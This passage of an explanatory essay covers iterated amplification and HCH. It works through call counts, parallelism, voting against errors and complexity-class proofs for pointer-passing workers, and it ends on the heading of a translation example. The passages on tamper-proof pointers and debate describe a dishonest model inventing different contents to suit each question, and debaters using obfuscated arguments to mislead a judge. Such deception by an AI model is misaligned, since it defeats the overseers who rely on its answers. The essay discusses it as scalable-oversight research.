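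Indirection may also add capability. One forum commenter described an overseer who has time to read a chapter of a mathematics textbook but may not gain the concepts needed to solve hard problems in the subject. Without those concepts, choosing the next step by intuition won't work, but a group might still work out the step by handling objects that no member can reason about directly. The commenter concluded that meta-execution is most useful when workers have tiny windows but could also help those with larger ones.

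### Repeat consultations and the human manager

Another reader of Christiano's post objected to the part that comes from strong HCH. After some rounds of iterated amplification, the current model, Aₖ, may be more capable than the human H who works with it. If H can consult the same copy of Aₖ repeatedly, H has little reason to split up the question and can instead give that copy the whole question and keep telling it to continue.

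The result might be better than a single answer from Aₖ because the copy has had longer to think, so the next model would still have something to learn. But nobody would have divided the task into parts. The reader argued that the scheme would then amount to one model using extra time to oversee the next, and that the human would contribute almost nothing. That might also work, but its safety would need a different argument, because the case for meta-execution depends on splitting the task into small pieces and showing each worker little of it.

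The same shortcut doesn't help in weak HCH, because each helper replies only once. If H forwards the whole question to Aₖ, H gets only the answer Aₖ would have given anyway. To do better, H has to split the question or compare several answers.

The reader suggested telling H not to rely on a single copy. H is a person and can follow that instruction, but doing so sacrifices some capability for security. The reader therefore doubted that strong HCH was a straightforward improvement on weak HCH.

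The shortcut is less useful when the window is small. A copy's history grows with each question it answers and soon exceeds what a low-bandwidth worker may read. To continue, the copy would have to put the history behind pointers and open it in pieces, which brings back the division of work that the shortcut was meant to avoid. The objection is therefore much stronger against the high-bandwidth version, where a capable model can read a long history and continue from it without help from H.

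## Counting and sorting a list of one million items

Workers can pass on Ought's list of a million items as a pointer, but someone still has to open the parts that the task depends on. The number of calls this takes depends on the task, the window size and how the pointers connect the items. Ought gives no figures, so the estimates below are illustrative arithmetic, not measurements. They assume one minute of work per call unless otherwise stated.

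### A chain of a million calls

Counting a million items along a chain, as in the earlier three-item example, takes a million nested questions, or about 694 days of nonstop work.

Extra workers don't speed up the count. A worker learns the pointer to the second item only by opening the first, so nobody can start in the middle. The replies then have to come back along the same chain, because a worker can't add one to a count it hasn't received. Fast parallel methods exist for chains like this, but they start with a processor at every item. Here, only one worker has a pointer at the start, and it leads to the first item.

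### The same items in a tree

Suppose instead that every view shows ten pointers. The top view points to ten lists of 100,000 items, each of these points to ten lists of 10,000, and so on down to groups of ten single items. The worker at the top asks ten helpers how many items their parts contain and adds up the replies, and the helpers do the same with their parts. The six levels contain 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 calls, or 111,111 in total.

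The tree needs fewer calls than the chain because each worker sees more at once. It is also far shallower, because the ten parts don't depend on one another. A tree with only two pointers per view separates these effects. It needs 999,999 calls, practically as many as the chain, but has only 20 levels, so with enough workers it takes about 20 minutes instead of 694 days. The layout of the data therefore affects depth much more than the number of items does.

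For n items and b pointers per view, a full tree needs

(n − 1) / (b − 1) calls and log n / log b levels,

with the number of levels rounded up.

If the list arrives as a chain, the workers must go through all of it to build the tree, which takes as long as counting the items. An ordinary program that stores the data can build the tree with almost no extra work. It can also include the number of items in each description, as in "a list of 1,000,000 items in ten parts", so that a worker can find the count with a single view.

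### What 1,000 workers can do

For a fixed number of workers p, the standard bound is

latency ≤ (tree size ÷ p) + depth.

Both quantities are in minutes here because each call takes one minute. The textbook chapter *Parallel Algorithms* calls them work and span. According to Stony Brook University's *CSE613 lecture 4*, the bound goes back to Graham in 1968 and Brent in 1974. It holds for any schedule in which no worker is idle while a call is ready.

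The proof considers how many calls are ready in each minute. If at least p are ready, every worker is busy, which can happen for at most (tree size ÷ p) minutes before the work runs out. If fewer than p are ready, the workers do all of them, which shortens the longest remaining chain by one call. The number of such minutes is therefore at most the depth of the tree.

For the tree with ten branches and 1,000 workers, the bound is 111 + 6, or about 117 minutes. No schedule could take less than 111 minutes, because the work takes that long even if no worker ever waits. Lecture slides from MIT (2024) use the same reasoning to show that such a schedule never takes more than twice as long as the best possible one. For the chain, 1,000 workers still need about 694 days.

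Every worker above the lowest of the six levels acts twice, first to split the task and later to combine the answers. If both steps together take one minute, the longest chain lasts six minutes. If each step takes a full minute because the worker has to reread the notes, the chain has five splits, one count and five additions, and lasts 11 minutes. The total work then rises to 122,222 minutes, and 1,000 workers need up to 133 minutes to finish it.

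The count can also stall if workers stay with a call while they wait for replies. Suppose 1,000 workers take the calls level by level. The first three levels occupy 111 of them and the fourth occupies the other 889. All 1,000 are then waiting for help that nobody is free to give, so the count never finishes. Ought prefers to bring in a new worker after each sub-question, which avoids this but adds some coordination overhead. The model in *Parallel Algorithms* leaves out scheduling overhead, which may be reasonable for processors but is doubtful for people.

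### Finding one item

Many tasks don't require opening the whole list. To find item number 483,291 in the tree, counting from zero, a worker follows the fifth pointer in the first view, the ninth in the second, and so on, one digit at a time. This takes six expansions. They must happen in order, so extra workers don't help, but one worker needs only six minutes. In a chain, the same search would take more than 483,000 expansions.

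This works because the worker knows the item's position. To find a particular name in an unsorted list, the workers may have to open every branch, which again takes 111,111 calls. If the list is alphabetical, each view could show the first name in every branch, and six expansions would again be enough.

### Sorting

Merge sort, a common sorting method, splits a list in half, sorts each half the same way, and merges the halves by repeatedly comparing the first remaining item in each and taking the smaller. A million items need about 20 rounds of halving, and merging takes up to a million comparisons per round. The total is about 20 million comparisons, which would take one worker 38 years at one comparison per minute.

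The halves can be sorted at the same time, but an ordinary merge goes through its items one by one. The last merge takes up to a million comparisons in a row, the one before it half a million, and the whole series about two million. Even an unlimited number of workers would need 3.8 years, only a tenth of the time one worker would need. *Parallel Algorithms* likewise concludes that this version of merge sort might use a few processors well for a million elements, but not dozens.

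The remedy in that chapter is to split the merge as well. A worker takes the middle item of the longer list and finds where it belongs in the other list. Everything smaller goes to one helper and everything larger to another, and the two helpers merge their parts at the same time. The sort's depth falls from a multiple of n to a multiple of (log₂ n)³, which is about 8,000 for a million items. If we ignore constant factors, 1,000 workers would need 20,000 + 8,000 minutes, or a little under three weeks.

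Splitting the merge requires jumping to the middle of a list, which a chain doesn't allow. The textbook version also writes its results to numbered positions in an array. Workers who can't change existing data would instead each return a pointer to their merged part, and the asker would join the two parts in a new term.

Lazy evaluation helps when the asker wants only the beginning of the sorted list. Finding the smallest item takes 999,999 comparisons, since every item except the winner must lose once, but these comparisons form a tournament only 20 rounds deep. Each further item takes at most 20 more comparisons, because only the previous winner's matches must be replayed. Finding the ten smallest items takes about 1,000,200 comparisons, instead of 20 million for the full sort. Strict laziness is a poor choice for the complete list because each item can't be found until the one before it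 has been.

### Comparing every pair

Some questions concern pairs of items, such as whether any two witness statements contradict each other. A collection of n statements has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is about 5 × 10¹¹ for a million statements. Checking them all would take one worker about 950,000 years, or 1,000 workers about 950 years.

The comparisons don't depend on one another, so depth isn't the obstacle here. A pointer makes each question short, as in "Does #1 contradict #2?", but somebody still has to ask it for every pair. Saving calls requires a method that doesn't need all the pairs. For exact duplicates, sorting works because it puts equal items next to each other, and a million further comparisons then find them. No such order puts contradictory statements next to each other, although the workers could first group the statements by subject and accept that they'll miss any contradictions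 between groups.

### How much a larger window saves

The table shows the number of calls for different window sizes. In the chain, each link holds as many items as the window can show. For merge sort, each call picks the smallest of the visible items, which are the first items of different sorted lists. For the pairs, each call takes two groups that together fill the window and compares all the visible items.

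| Items or pointers in view | Counting along a chain | Counting in a tree | Levels, or expansions per lookup | Merge sort | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500,000 | 999,999 | 20 | 20 million | 5 × 10¹¹ |
| 10 | 100,000 | 111,111 | 6 | 6 million | 2 × 10¹⁰ |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10,101 | 3 | 3 million | 2 × 10⁸ |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,001 | 2 | 2 million | 2 million |

Comparing pairs benefits most from a larger window, because a window ten times as large covers about a hundred times as many pairs. Merge sort benefits least, because each call still places only one item. In the last row, the chain and the tree need almost the same number of calls, but the chain's calls must run one after another and take 17 hours, while the tree's calls form two levels.

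Assuming that every call takes one minute overstates the benefit of large windows. At one second per item, a window of ten items takes ten seconds to read and a window of 1,000 takes almost 17 minutes. Counting in a tree then takes 11.6 days of total work with the larger window, only slightly less than the 12.9 days with the smaller one. With unlimited workers, the larger window is slower, taking 33 minutes instead of one, because fewer people can read at the same time. It also loses the security that short inputs were meant to provide.

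### Reusing decisions about unopened lists

Memoization can remove most of the human work from counting a long list if the workers keep enough of the data behind pointers. In Ought's example, a worker who receives "What is the length of list #1?" first asks whether #1 is empty. If it is, the worker answers 0. Otherwise the worker asks for the rest of the list and receives #2, then asks for the length of #2 and receives #3. The worker then asks "What is 1 + #3?", receives #4, and answers #4.

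This worker makes only six different decisions, five for a non-empty list and one for an empty list. None of them depends on the items or the length of the list, because the worker sees even the returned number only as the pointer #3. Once the system stores these six decisions, it can reuse them at every link of every chain.

The earlier count of a three-item list also took six decisions, but there the worker could see the helper's number. Seeing 0 and seeing 1 were different situations, each needing its own decision, so a million items would have required 1,000,003 decisions. Hiding that number reduces this to six, plus whatever the helpers need. The helper who adds one also needs few decisions if a number opens into its last digit and a pointer to the rest. That helper handles only ten possible digits, and passes the addition on to the remaining digits when the last digit is 9. A few dozen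 decisions should be enough to count a list of any length.

The chain still has a million links, but a computer now follows it. At 15 stored decisions per item and a thousandth of a second per decision, the count takes about four hours instead of 694 days.

Sorting gains less from reuse than counting does. The system can reuse the decision to put #3 before #4 only after somebody has opened both items and found that #3 is smaller. If all million items are different, almost every comparison is new. If they take only 1,000 different values, there are 499,500 different pairs to judge, however long the list is.

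When a stored answer is wrong, the mistake recurs every time the same situation arises. For example, if the worker who decides what to do with an empty list answers 1 instead of 0, every later count is one too high.

### One error in 100,000 calls

Suppose workers make a mistake in one call out of 100,000. The probability that all 111,111 calls in the tree succeed is then 0.99999¹¹¹¹¹¹, or about 33%. For the million calls along the chain, it is about 1 in 22,000, and for the 20 million comparisons of merge sort it is practically zero. For the tree to count correctly 99% of the time, workers could make at most one mistake in 11 million calls. If a tree of 50 calls chose each step, as in meta-execution, the count would need more than five million calls, and workers would have to be even more accurate.

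These figures are based on the assumption that any mistake ruins the result, but in a count, the effect of a mistake depends on where it happens. A worker at the bottom who overlooks one item changes the total by one, while a worker at the top who overlooks one branch leaves out 100,000 items. If a rough total is good enough, it makes sense to focus checking on the upper levels, which contain few calls.

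The simplest protection is to give every call to three workers and accept the majority answer. With an error rate q, at least two of the three are wrong with probability

3q² − 2q³,

which is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ for q = 1/100,000. The probability that any of the 111,111 votes goes wrong falls from 67% to about 1 in 30,000. The number of calls triples to 333,333, and 1,000 workers need about 339 minutes instead of 117. The depth hardly changes, because the three workers can act at the same time.

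Asking the third worker only when the first two disagree gives the same protection with fewer calls. Disagreements would occur about twice in the whole count, so the total is about 222,224 calls. If workers were much less reliable, making one error in 1,000 calls, the count would succeed only 72% of the time even with three votes.

Voting also conflicts with memoization. If the system reuses the first worker's stored answer for the second and third calls, it counts that answer three times. It has to make a fresh call for each vote and store only the winning answer.

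Voting doesn't help with mistakes that the workers share. If one call in a million misleads every worker in the same way, a tree of 111,111 calls has a 10.5% chance of containing at least one such call. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) attributes shared errors in language models to common training, the wording of the prompt and models influencing one another.

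### The million-step experiment

The 20-disk puzzle that Meyerson and colleagues solved without error is a practical test of these calculations, although it uses no pointers. Each call passes the new position to the next by value, so the run is a chain of 1,048,575 steps.

The researchers calculated in advance how large a lead the winning answer needed. For s steps, a success rate p per call and a target probability t for the whole task, the required lead is

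k = ln(t^(−1/s) − 1) / ln((1 − p)/p),

rounded up. With t = 0.95 and p = 0.999, the formula gives 2.4, so they required a lead of three. The difference between two and three is large. By the same model, a lead of two would have completed the puzzle 35% of the time, and a lead of three completes it 99.9% of the time. The required lead grows very slowly with the length of the task, and a task a thousand times as long would need a lead of only four.

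The expected number of calls is roughly

s · k / (v(2p − 1)),

where v is the share of responses that the system doesn't discard for their length or format. If v is close to 1, the puzzle takes about 3.15 million calls. The votes on a step can run in parallel, but the steps can't, so Meyerson and colleagues expect the time to grow in proportion to the number of steps. At one second per step, a million steps would take 12 days.

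The analysis also covers calls that make m moves instead of one. Two answers count as the same vote only if all their moves match, and longer answers match less often. The cost therefore contains the factor 1/pᵐ⁻¹, where p is the accuracy per move. For p = 0.999, this factor is only 1.1 for 100 moves and 2.7 for 1,000, but about 22,000 for 10,000 moves. The model assumes that p stays the same in a long answer, which favors longer calls.

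To choose a model, the researchers measured error rates on a random sample of steps before paying for the full run. A small model without extended reasoning was the cheapest of the commercial models they compared, though others made fewer mistakes. In two separate runs of that model on 10,000 steps, no step went wrong both times, which suggested that its errors were close to independent.

Errors in the full run weren't entirely independent. If they had been, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two steps. The number was much higher before the researchers discarded long and badly formatted answers. Roughly one in ten answers longer than about 700 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) was wrong. In sample answers from the step that needed 18 rounds of voting, the model mistook the bottom disk on a peg for the top one in more than one call.

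*LEAD* describes a puzzle on which voting fails much sooner. In Checkers Jumping, a player swaps two blocks of n pieces on a single row by sliding and jumping, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. Given the strategy and asked for one move per call, under the same three-vote-lead rule, o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles with n = 11, 16% with n = 12 and none with n = 13, which takes only 195 moves. The model was almost always right on most moves, but on a few it was wrong more than half the time.

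On such moves, extra votes do harm. By the formula for voting with a required lead, if a worker is right 40% of the time, the correct answer wins with probability 23% for a lead of three and 1.7% for a lead of ten. The method in *LEAD* instead responds to disagreement by asking the model to continue for eight moves, so that the consequences of a bad move can show up. This raised the success rate for n = 13 from zero to 76%, which shows that the smallest possible step isn't always the most reliable one, although the model has to read and write more in each call. The hard moves differed between models, which suggests that a mixed group of voters might do better than copies of one model.

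A different division of the Towers of Hanoi would remove the long chain. To move 20 disks, a worker can ask one helper how to move the upper 19 out of the way, move the largest disk, and ask another helper how to put the 19 back on top. The worker's answer is a short term: "first do #1, then move disk 20, then do #2". The call tree still has 1,048,575 calls, but only 20 levels. Most of the questions are repeats, so memoization leaves only 57 different ones, and a program can write out the million moves by following the pointers. This division would have defeated the experiment's purpose of testing reliability over a million steps, but it shows that the chain was long because of the chosen procedure, not the puzzle.

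*Shattering the Illusion* (2025), an announcement from Cognizant, whose laboratory led the work, describes the result as the execution of a known plan. In a preliminary experiment, Meyerson and colleagues also let the model decide how to split a multiplication into two simpler problems and combine the results. Other calls to the model voted on the proposed splits and the combined answers. With enough votes, the system correctly multiplied every pair of five-digit numbers in the test and about 95% of the pairs of six-digit numbers.

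## Running a Turing machine through pointers

Counting a list and solving a puzzle have known procedures, so the main question was how many calls they take. If the number of calls doesn't matter, we can ask which problems an amplification scheme could solve at all. Evan Hubinger studied this question for several AI safety proposals in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020). He proved that HCH workers who can pass pointers can solve every problem that some computer program is certain to solve eventually.

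### The classes and the assumptions

Theorists sort yes-or-no problems into complexity classes by how much time or memory a program needs as the length of the question, n, grows. Four classes matter here, and each includes the ones before it:

- P: problems that a program can solve in a number of steps no larger than some fixed power of n, such as n³
- PSPACE: problems that a program can solve with that much memory, however long it takes
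- EXP: problems that a program can solve in exponentially many steps, such as 2ⁿ
- R: all decidable problems, meaning those that some program always answers correctly in the end, with no limit on time or memory

For n = 100, n³ is a million and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

Hubinger assumes that the human H can solve any problem in P and nothing harder. Training can produce a model M of unlimited power, and H can ask M questions during training and get the answers at once. The training loss is

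loss = −E[log Pr(M gives the answer that H would give with M's help)],

averaged over all possible questions. It reaches zero only when M answers every question exactly as H would while consulting M. This is the definition of HCH, so one can work out what an optimal model does by imagining another worker in place of each call to M.

A proposal "accesses" a class if, for every problem in the class, H has a strategy under which every optimal model answers correctly. H doesn't need to be able to check those answers, because H can trust them if the model is known to be optimal. The results are lower bounds, so a proposal may do more than Hubinger proved.

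### Copying the whole tape

In the proofs, workers imitate a Turing machine, an idealised computer with a fixed table of rules, a tape divided into cells, and a head that reads and writes one cell at a time. At each step, the symbol under the head and the machine's current state determine what the head writes, where it moves, and which state comes next. A Turing machine can run any computer program, so workers who can imitate every Turing machine that halts can solve every problem in R.

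As a small example, take a machine that checks whether one can add 1 to a binary number without needing an extra digit. It starts at the last digit in a state called "carry". If it reads 1, it writes 0 and moves left. If it reads 0, it writes 1 and accepts. If it reaches a blank cell beyond the first digit, it rejects. For the number 1011, three workers receive these messages:

| Step | Left of the head | Under the head | Right of the head | What the worker does |
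|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 1 | nothing | Writes 0, moves left, asks the next worker |
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 0 | Writes 0, moves left, asks the next worker |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 00 | Writes 1 and replies "accept" |

The first two workers pass this reply back unchanged. (The example puts the number on the tape, whereas Hubinger starts with a blank tape and includes the text of the problem in every message.)

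As with counting a list, correct steps give a correct answer, provided that the machine halts.

Without pointers, every worker has to read the whole tape and write it out again for the next worker. H has only polynomial time for this, so the tape can't be longer than some fixed power of n, and the proof covers only PSPACE. The run can still be extremely long. A machine with ten states and 100 cells, each containing 0 or 1, has 10 × 100 × 2¹⁰⁰ possible configurations, or about 10³³. If it returned to an earlier configuration, it would repeat itself forever, so a machine that halts takes at most about 10³³ steps, each of which needs its own call.

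### Two lists that meet at the head

With pointers, the workers can store the tape as two lists. One starts with the cell just left of the head and runs left, and the other starts with the cell just right of the head and runs right.

The worker in step 1 sees "state carry, symbol 1, left tape #1, right tape #2". The worker expands #1 and gets "the list with first symbol 1 and remaining symbols #3", so the next symbol under the head is 1. The worker then asks somebody else about "state carry, symbol 1, left tape #3, right tape (the list with first symbol 0 and remaining symbols #2)". The new 0 is the first cell of the right-hand list, and nobody has copied any other cell.

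Each step opens at most one cell and creates at most one, so the message stays short however long the tape is. For a machine that takes a million steps on a tape of a million cells, workers without pointers would copy about 10¹² symbols, while workers with pointers would create at most about a million new cells. The old and new versions of the tape share all unchanged cells, which is safe because workers never alter existing objects.

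Hubinger describes the lists as doubly linked, with each cell pointing to both neighbours, but one-way lists are enough because workers add and remove cells only at the end next to the head. One-way lists also fit better with the rule against altering objects, since adding a cell to the front of a doubly linked list would mean changing the old first cell to point back to the new one.

Since the tape no longer has to fit into a message, the proof works for every Turing machine that is certain to halt, which gives R. If the machine never halts, the chain of questions never ends either, just as when Hugh forwards every question unchanged.

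With memoization, people would have to make only 12 decisions for the example machine, however long the binary number is.

### Naming a cell by its step and position

In a follow-up on 22 July 2020, Hubinger proved, with some help from Sam Eisenstat, that HCH can reach EXP even without pointers. In this version, nobody receives the tape. The workers ask one another two kinds of short question:

- What state is the machine in after step i, and which symbol is under the head?
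- Which symbol is j cells to the right of the head after step i? (A negative j means cells to the left.)

To answer the first question, a worker asks what, after step i − 1, the state was, which symbol was under the head, and which symbols were on either side of it. The worker then uses the table of rules to find the new state and the symbol now under the head.

To answer the second, a worker asks for the state and the symbol under the head after step i − 1 and works out how the head moved. If the question is about the cell the head has just left, the answer is the symbol the machine wrote there. (Hubinger's formula returns the symbol from before the step, which appears to be a mistake.) Any other cell is unchanged, so the worker asks which symbol that cell held one step earlier, adjusting j for the head's movement. A worker can answer questions about step 0 without help, because everybody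 knows the starting tape.

The first worker calculates an upper bound on the number of steps the machine takes to halt, and asks for the machine's state at that step. For a problem in EXP, this bound may be as large as 2ⁿ, but it has only about n binary digits. The position j also stays short, because the head moves at most one cell per step. Workers can therefore read and write every message in polynomial time, even if the tape is exponentially long.

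A phrase like "three cells left of the head after step 40" works much like a pointer. Unlike "memory location 1724", it specifies a time as well as a place, so what it refers to never changes. But such phrases get longer as the computation does, while a pointer always appears to the worker as something as short as #1. For problems far beyond EXP, even the step number is too long to write down.

*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* uses a very similar construction for language models that call themselves. A model whose context window holds S tokens, including the problem, can use recursive calls to solve any problem that takes up to about 2ˢ steps, ignoring constant factors in the exponent. Without recursive calls, the limit is roughly S² steps.

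The same work proves that no scheme with messages of limited length can go beyond exponential time, unless its tools are themselves more powerful. Limiting the length also limits the number of different messages. For example, an alphabet of 30 characters and a limit of ten characters per message allow about 6 × 10¹⁴ messages. If answering a message ever led back to the same message, the computation would never end, so no chain of calls in a computation that finishes can be longer than the number of possible messages. Pointers avoid this limit because two messages that look identical to the worker, such as "What is the length of #1?", can refer to different objects.

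### Counting the calls

The method without pointers can require far more calls. A question about the state leads to three others, and a question about a cell leads to at most two. If A(T) is the number of calls needed to find the state after step T, and B(T) is the number needed to find a cell, then

A(T) = 1 + A(T − 1) + 2B(T − 1)

B(T) ≤ 1 + A(T − 1) + B(T − 1),

with A(0) = B(0) = 1. In the worst case, the number of calls grows by a factor of 1 + √2, or about 2.4, with every step.

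Many of these calls repeat the same question, so memoization greatly reduces the number of calls. For the point k steps before the end, workers ask at most one different question about the state and 2k about cells, for a total of at most (T + 1)² over all steps. The table leaves out the call to the first worker, who receives the original problem.

| Steps of the machine | With pointers | Without pointers or memoization, at most | Without pointers but with memoization, at most |
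|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 13,859 | 121 |
| 20 | 20 | 93 million | 441 |
| 100 | 100 | 4 × 10³⁸ | 10,201 |
| 1 million | 1 million | a number with over 380,000 digits | 10¹² |

The version in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* can take about 4ᵀ calls without memoization, partly because it queries the head's position separately.

With pointers, memoization doesn't shorten the chain of calls, because a machine that halts never repeats a configuration. The depth is about T in all three cases, since each step depends on the result of the previous one. Pointers therefore remove the limit on tape size but don't reduce the depth.

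### Can real models come close to the optimum?

A reader of Hubinger's post questioned whether the results are relevant to real systems. The reader argued that an optimal model under HCH or debate would solve problems outside P, which no physical machine can do, so no real machine can be an optimal model. Existing safety arguments for these schemes are about optimal models, so by this argument they would not show that the machines people actually train are safe.

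Hubinger agreed that arguments about the optimum don't necessarily apply to real models, but he didn't think this counted against the schemes. He thought it meant that researchers needed guarantees that also hold away from the optimum. Another commenter noted that ordinary computers can run algorithms for problems outside P, but that these take far too long on large inputs. The reader replied that the first premise was about what machines can do in practice.

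Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, thought the reader was taking the complexity classes too literally. Shah could solve any satisfiability puzzle (a set of logical conditions to meet all at once) with fewer than ten clauses, even though large ones are known to be hard, but he couldn't multiply a trillion numbers, which is a problem in P. He saw the polynomial-time human as an analogy for a person with limited abilities. On that reading, the reader's first premise becomes the claim that nobody can build a machine that solves problems H can't, which is much less plausible.

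The reader answered that P had to be taken literally, because the proofs have H do things that people don't typically do. Hubinger said he had assumed what he needed for the proofs to work. He thought it reasonable to treat them as something like analogies that help compare how powerful the proposals are in theory.

Shah found these proofs less convincing than the original one for debate, in which two models argue before a human judge. That proof relies on narrowing down a disagreement, which is also the reason to expect debate to encourage honesty in practice, but he didn't expect any of these schemes to work by simulating Turing machines. He still considered the proofs a useful check, much as he would trust a learning algorithm more if it provably reached the best solution under ideal conditions.

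An experiment in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* gives some idea of how far a trained model can be from the optimum. The researchers trained a small model to reproduce an exact solver's search through positions in 4×4 Go, with a separate recursive call for each position examined. Even when given the correct preceding text at every step, the model predicted only 91.8% of the searches without error on new positions similar to those in training, and 38.5% on positions that required longer searches.

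Recursion still helped a great deal, since a model that wrote the whole search in one sequence scored only 1.0% on the longer searches. But recursion also used more tokens, averaging 9,876 on the longer searches across about 316 separate contexts, compared with 6,956 in a single sequence.

### Pointers that nobody can tamper with

The proof that HCH reaches R also assumes that a pointer always stands for the same object. Suppose a worker writes 1 in a cell at step 40, and the head returns to that cell at step 90. If the pointer now opens to 0, the final answer may be wrong even though every worker did their step correctly.

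In annotated functional programming, an ordinary program stores the objects and can keep them unchanged. This is harder to guarantee when an AI model supplies the contents, especially with lazy evaluation, because a dishonest model could make up different contents to suit each question. The theory avoids this problem by assuming that the model commits to the whole object before anybody opens part of it.

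In practice, a program could record a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the object, and reject contents that don't match it. This would stop most tampering, but it wouldn't satisfy the proof's assumptions. Because the hash has a fixed length, many objects share the same one, and a model with unlimited computing power could find two that do.

Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the original debate proposal, discussed a pointer scheme for debate in June 2025. In it, two debaters can commit to a table of any size and share pointers to its cells with each other and the judge. They can also move a pointer to a neighbouring cell, and the judge can verify the move.

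Such a table could record a whole computation, with one row for each step and one column for each cell of the tape. Each entry depends only on three neighbouring entries in the row above. If one debater presents a false table, the other can point to the first wrong entry, and the judge only has to open that entry and the three above it. If the mistake is in the first row, the judge compares it with the starting tape instead. The judge no longer has to follow a long chain of calls, but the debaters still have to carry out the computation.

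A commenter worried that a dishonest debater could keep the judge busy forever. Irving replied that the judge's work is limited to a fixed polynomial in the size of the input, and that a dishonest debater can't force an honest one to do much more work than usual. He still called the scheme "very silly", because no computer has unlimited memory. The pointers could also be too long to show to the judge.

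His main point was that results like these should relativise, meaning that they should still hold when everyone can consult a black box, called an oracle. In AI safety, the oracle can stand for human judgement, because we can ask people questions but can't write their judgement out as a formula.

The theorem IP = PSPACE shows that a single untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time judge of the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, but its proof doesn't carry over to computations that consult an oracle, such as a human's judgement. The proof turns the problem into equations and evaluates them at values that don't correspond to any question one could ask a person. With two competing debaters, the judge can decide any problem in PSPACE without this technique. The pointer version of HCH also works with an oracle, because a worker who needs a human judgement at some step can ask for it.

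A second debater isn't always necessary. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) presents proofs with one prover that work if the result doesn't change when a small fraction of the oracle's answers are wrong. They also work if the oracle has the structure of a low-degree polynomial.

The original theory of debate combined a polynomial-time judge with AI models of unlimited computing power. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a later version in which any computation can consult human judgement in a single step. It also discusses obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments containing a mistake that the honest debater can't locate. They would be a problem for the table as well, because the judge can check an entry with little work only if somebody knows which one to open.

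Results about complexity classes also don't show how much the judge has to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces debate query complexity, the smallest number of bits a judge must inspect to decide a debate correctly.

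## Translating a sentence that no worker may read whole

The workers in Hubinger's proofs follow a table of rules written in advance, but a good translator has no such table and couldn't write down everything they know. Someone who has read and heard French for years can usually turn a French sentence into natural English, but much of what they know comes to mind only when they read the whole sentence. If low-bandwidth workers each see only a few words, none of them can fully use that knowledge.

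Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's designs, proposed this example, and Christiano accepted it in *Universality and Security Amplification*. He proposed splitting the sentence anyway and tolerating a worse translation. After enough rounds of amplification, the system might know no French and have to look words up in a dictionary. He called the result an "impoverished overseer", who can respond only to the billion most common queries. He thought this could still be acceptable if enough copies of that overseer could together become arbitrarily capable and learn from outside sources what they no longer knew.

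In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), Dai returned to the example and argued that the same loss would affect how well the system understands requests and helps its users. Christiano and Saunders tried to show in the discussion below the post how the work could be split up.

### Facts in the text and skill in the reader

Pointers help when the facts a task depends on are in the object pointed to, as when workers count the items in a long list. *Capability amplification*, which Christiano published in October 2016, describes a task where the facts are in the worker. He imagines that his brain contains a random function f, which assigns 0 or 1 to every string of binary digits. The only way to learn the value of a string is to give it to him, one digit per second, and wait for his reply. If he has time for only N digits, no amount of amplification can evaluate f on longer strings.

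With a window of ten digits, workers could collect the values of all 1,024 ten-digit strings and still know nothing about the value of a 20-digit string, because the function is random. Their guesses would be right half the time, however many calls they made.

Translation falls between these two cases. Workers can build up much of a sentence's meaning from its parts, but a translator uses some skills only when reading the whole sentence. Christiano (2020), in *Inaccessible Information*, describes a similar difficulty with AI models. A model that predicts what Alice will say next may represent her thoughts in detail and still be unable to answer "What is Alice thinking?" People could learn what it knows only indirectly, for example by asking what Alice would say in other circumstances. Similarly, the best way to find out what a translator knows is to give them whole sentences to translate,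 which a small window prevents.

### Six workers and five words

Christiano suggested going from the source text to a representation of its meaning, and from there to the target language. To find the meaning of a phrase, a worker divides it in two, asks for the most plausible meanings of each part, and then asks how plausible each combination is. The worker does this for every place where the phrase can be divided.

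Suppose the workers have to translate "The sheep left the pen" into French. A pen can be a writing tool or an enclosure, "left" can mean "went out of" or "left behind", and French has a different word for each meaning. The table follows one of the four ways to divide the sentence. For simplicity, each label keeps the same number throughout.

| Worker | Question | What the worker expands | Reply |
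|---|---|---|---|
| A | What does #1 mean? | #1: the phrase made up of #2 and #3 | #2 did what F chose |
| B | What could #2 mean? | #2: "the sheep" | #6: one sheep, or several |
| C | What could #3 mean? | #3: the phrase made up of #4 and #5, then the replies from D and E | #7: went out of an animal enclosure, or left a writing tool behind |
| D | What could #4 mean? | #4: "left" | Went out of, or left behind |
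| E | What could #5 mean? | #5: "the pen" | A writing tool, or an animal enclosure |
| F | Which action in #7 is most plausible for #6? | #6 and #7 | Went out of an animal enclosure |

C considers four combinations and drops the two odd ones, such as going out of a writing tool. F then resolves the ambiguity without seeing the word "pen", because F knows that farmers keep sheep in enclosures and that sheep don't carry writing tools. Nobody had to write this knowledge down, and F can still use it after the task is split because the question that calls for it fits in F's window.

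The number of sheep is still unclear, and French requires a choice between "le mouton" and "les moutons". The sentence doesn't specify it, but the surrounding text might. A worker with a pointer to the previous page can ask "How many sheep does #8 mention?", and helpers can search the page for the answer.

The choice between "enclos" and "parc" for the enclosure is harder to split up. A bilingual reader may feel that one sounds better in this sentence without being able to explain why. A worker who sees only one word can imagine sentences that contain it but, as a participant in the discussion noted, can't know whether any resembles the actual text.

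Dai asked for a worked example with a subtler ambiguity. His sentence was about a teacher's pupils, and said that "some of the undisciplined children" could keep still only for seconds. Literally, this means that only some of the undisciplined children were restless, but the writer may have meant that the undisciplined ones generally were.

Christiano's sketch reached the literal reading. He said workers would have to go much deeper to find the other, perhaps by searching a large database for similar idiomatic uses or by looking for meanings that a writer could easily confuse with the literal one. This supports Dai's concern that such workers would take language too literally and not notice that they had missed anything.

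### A billion questions about 20 words

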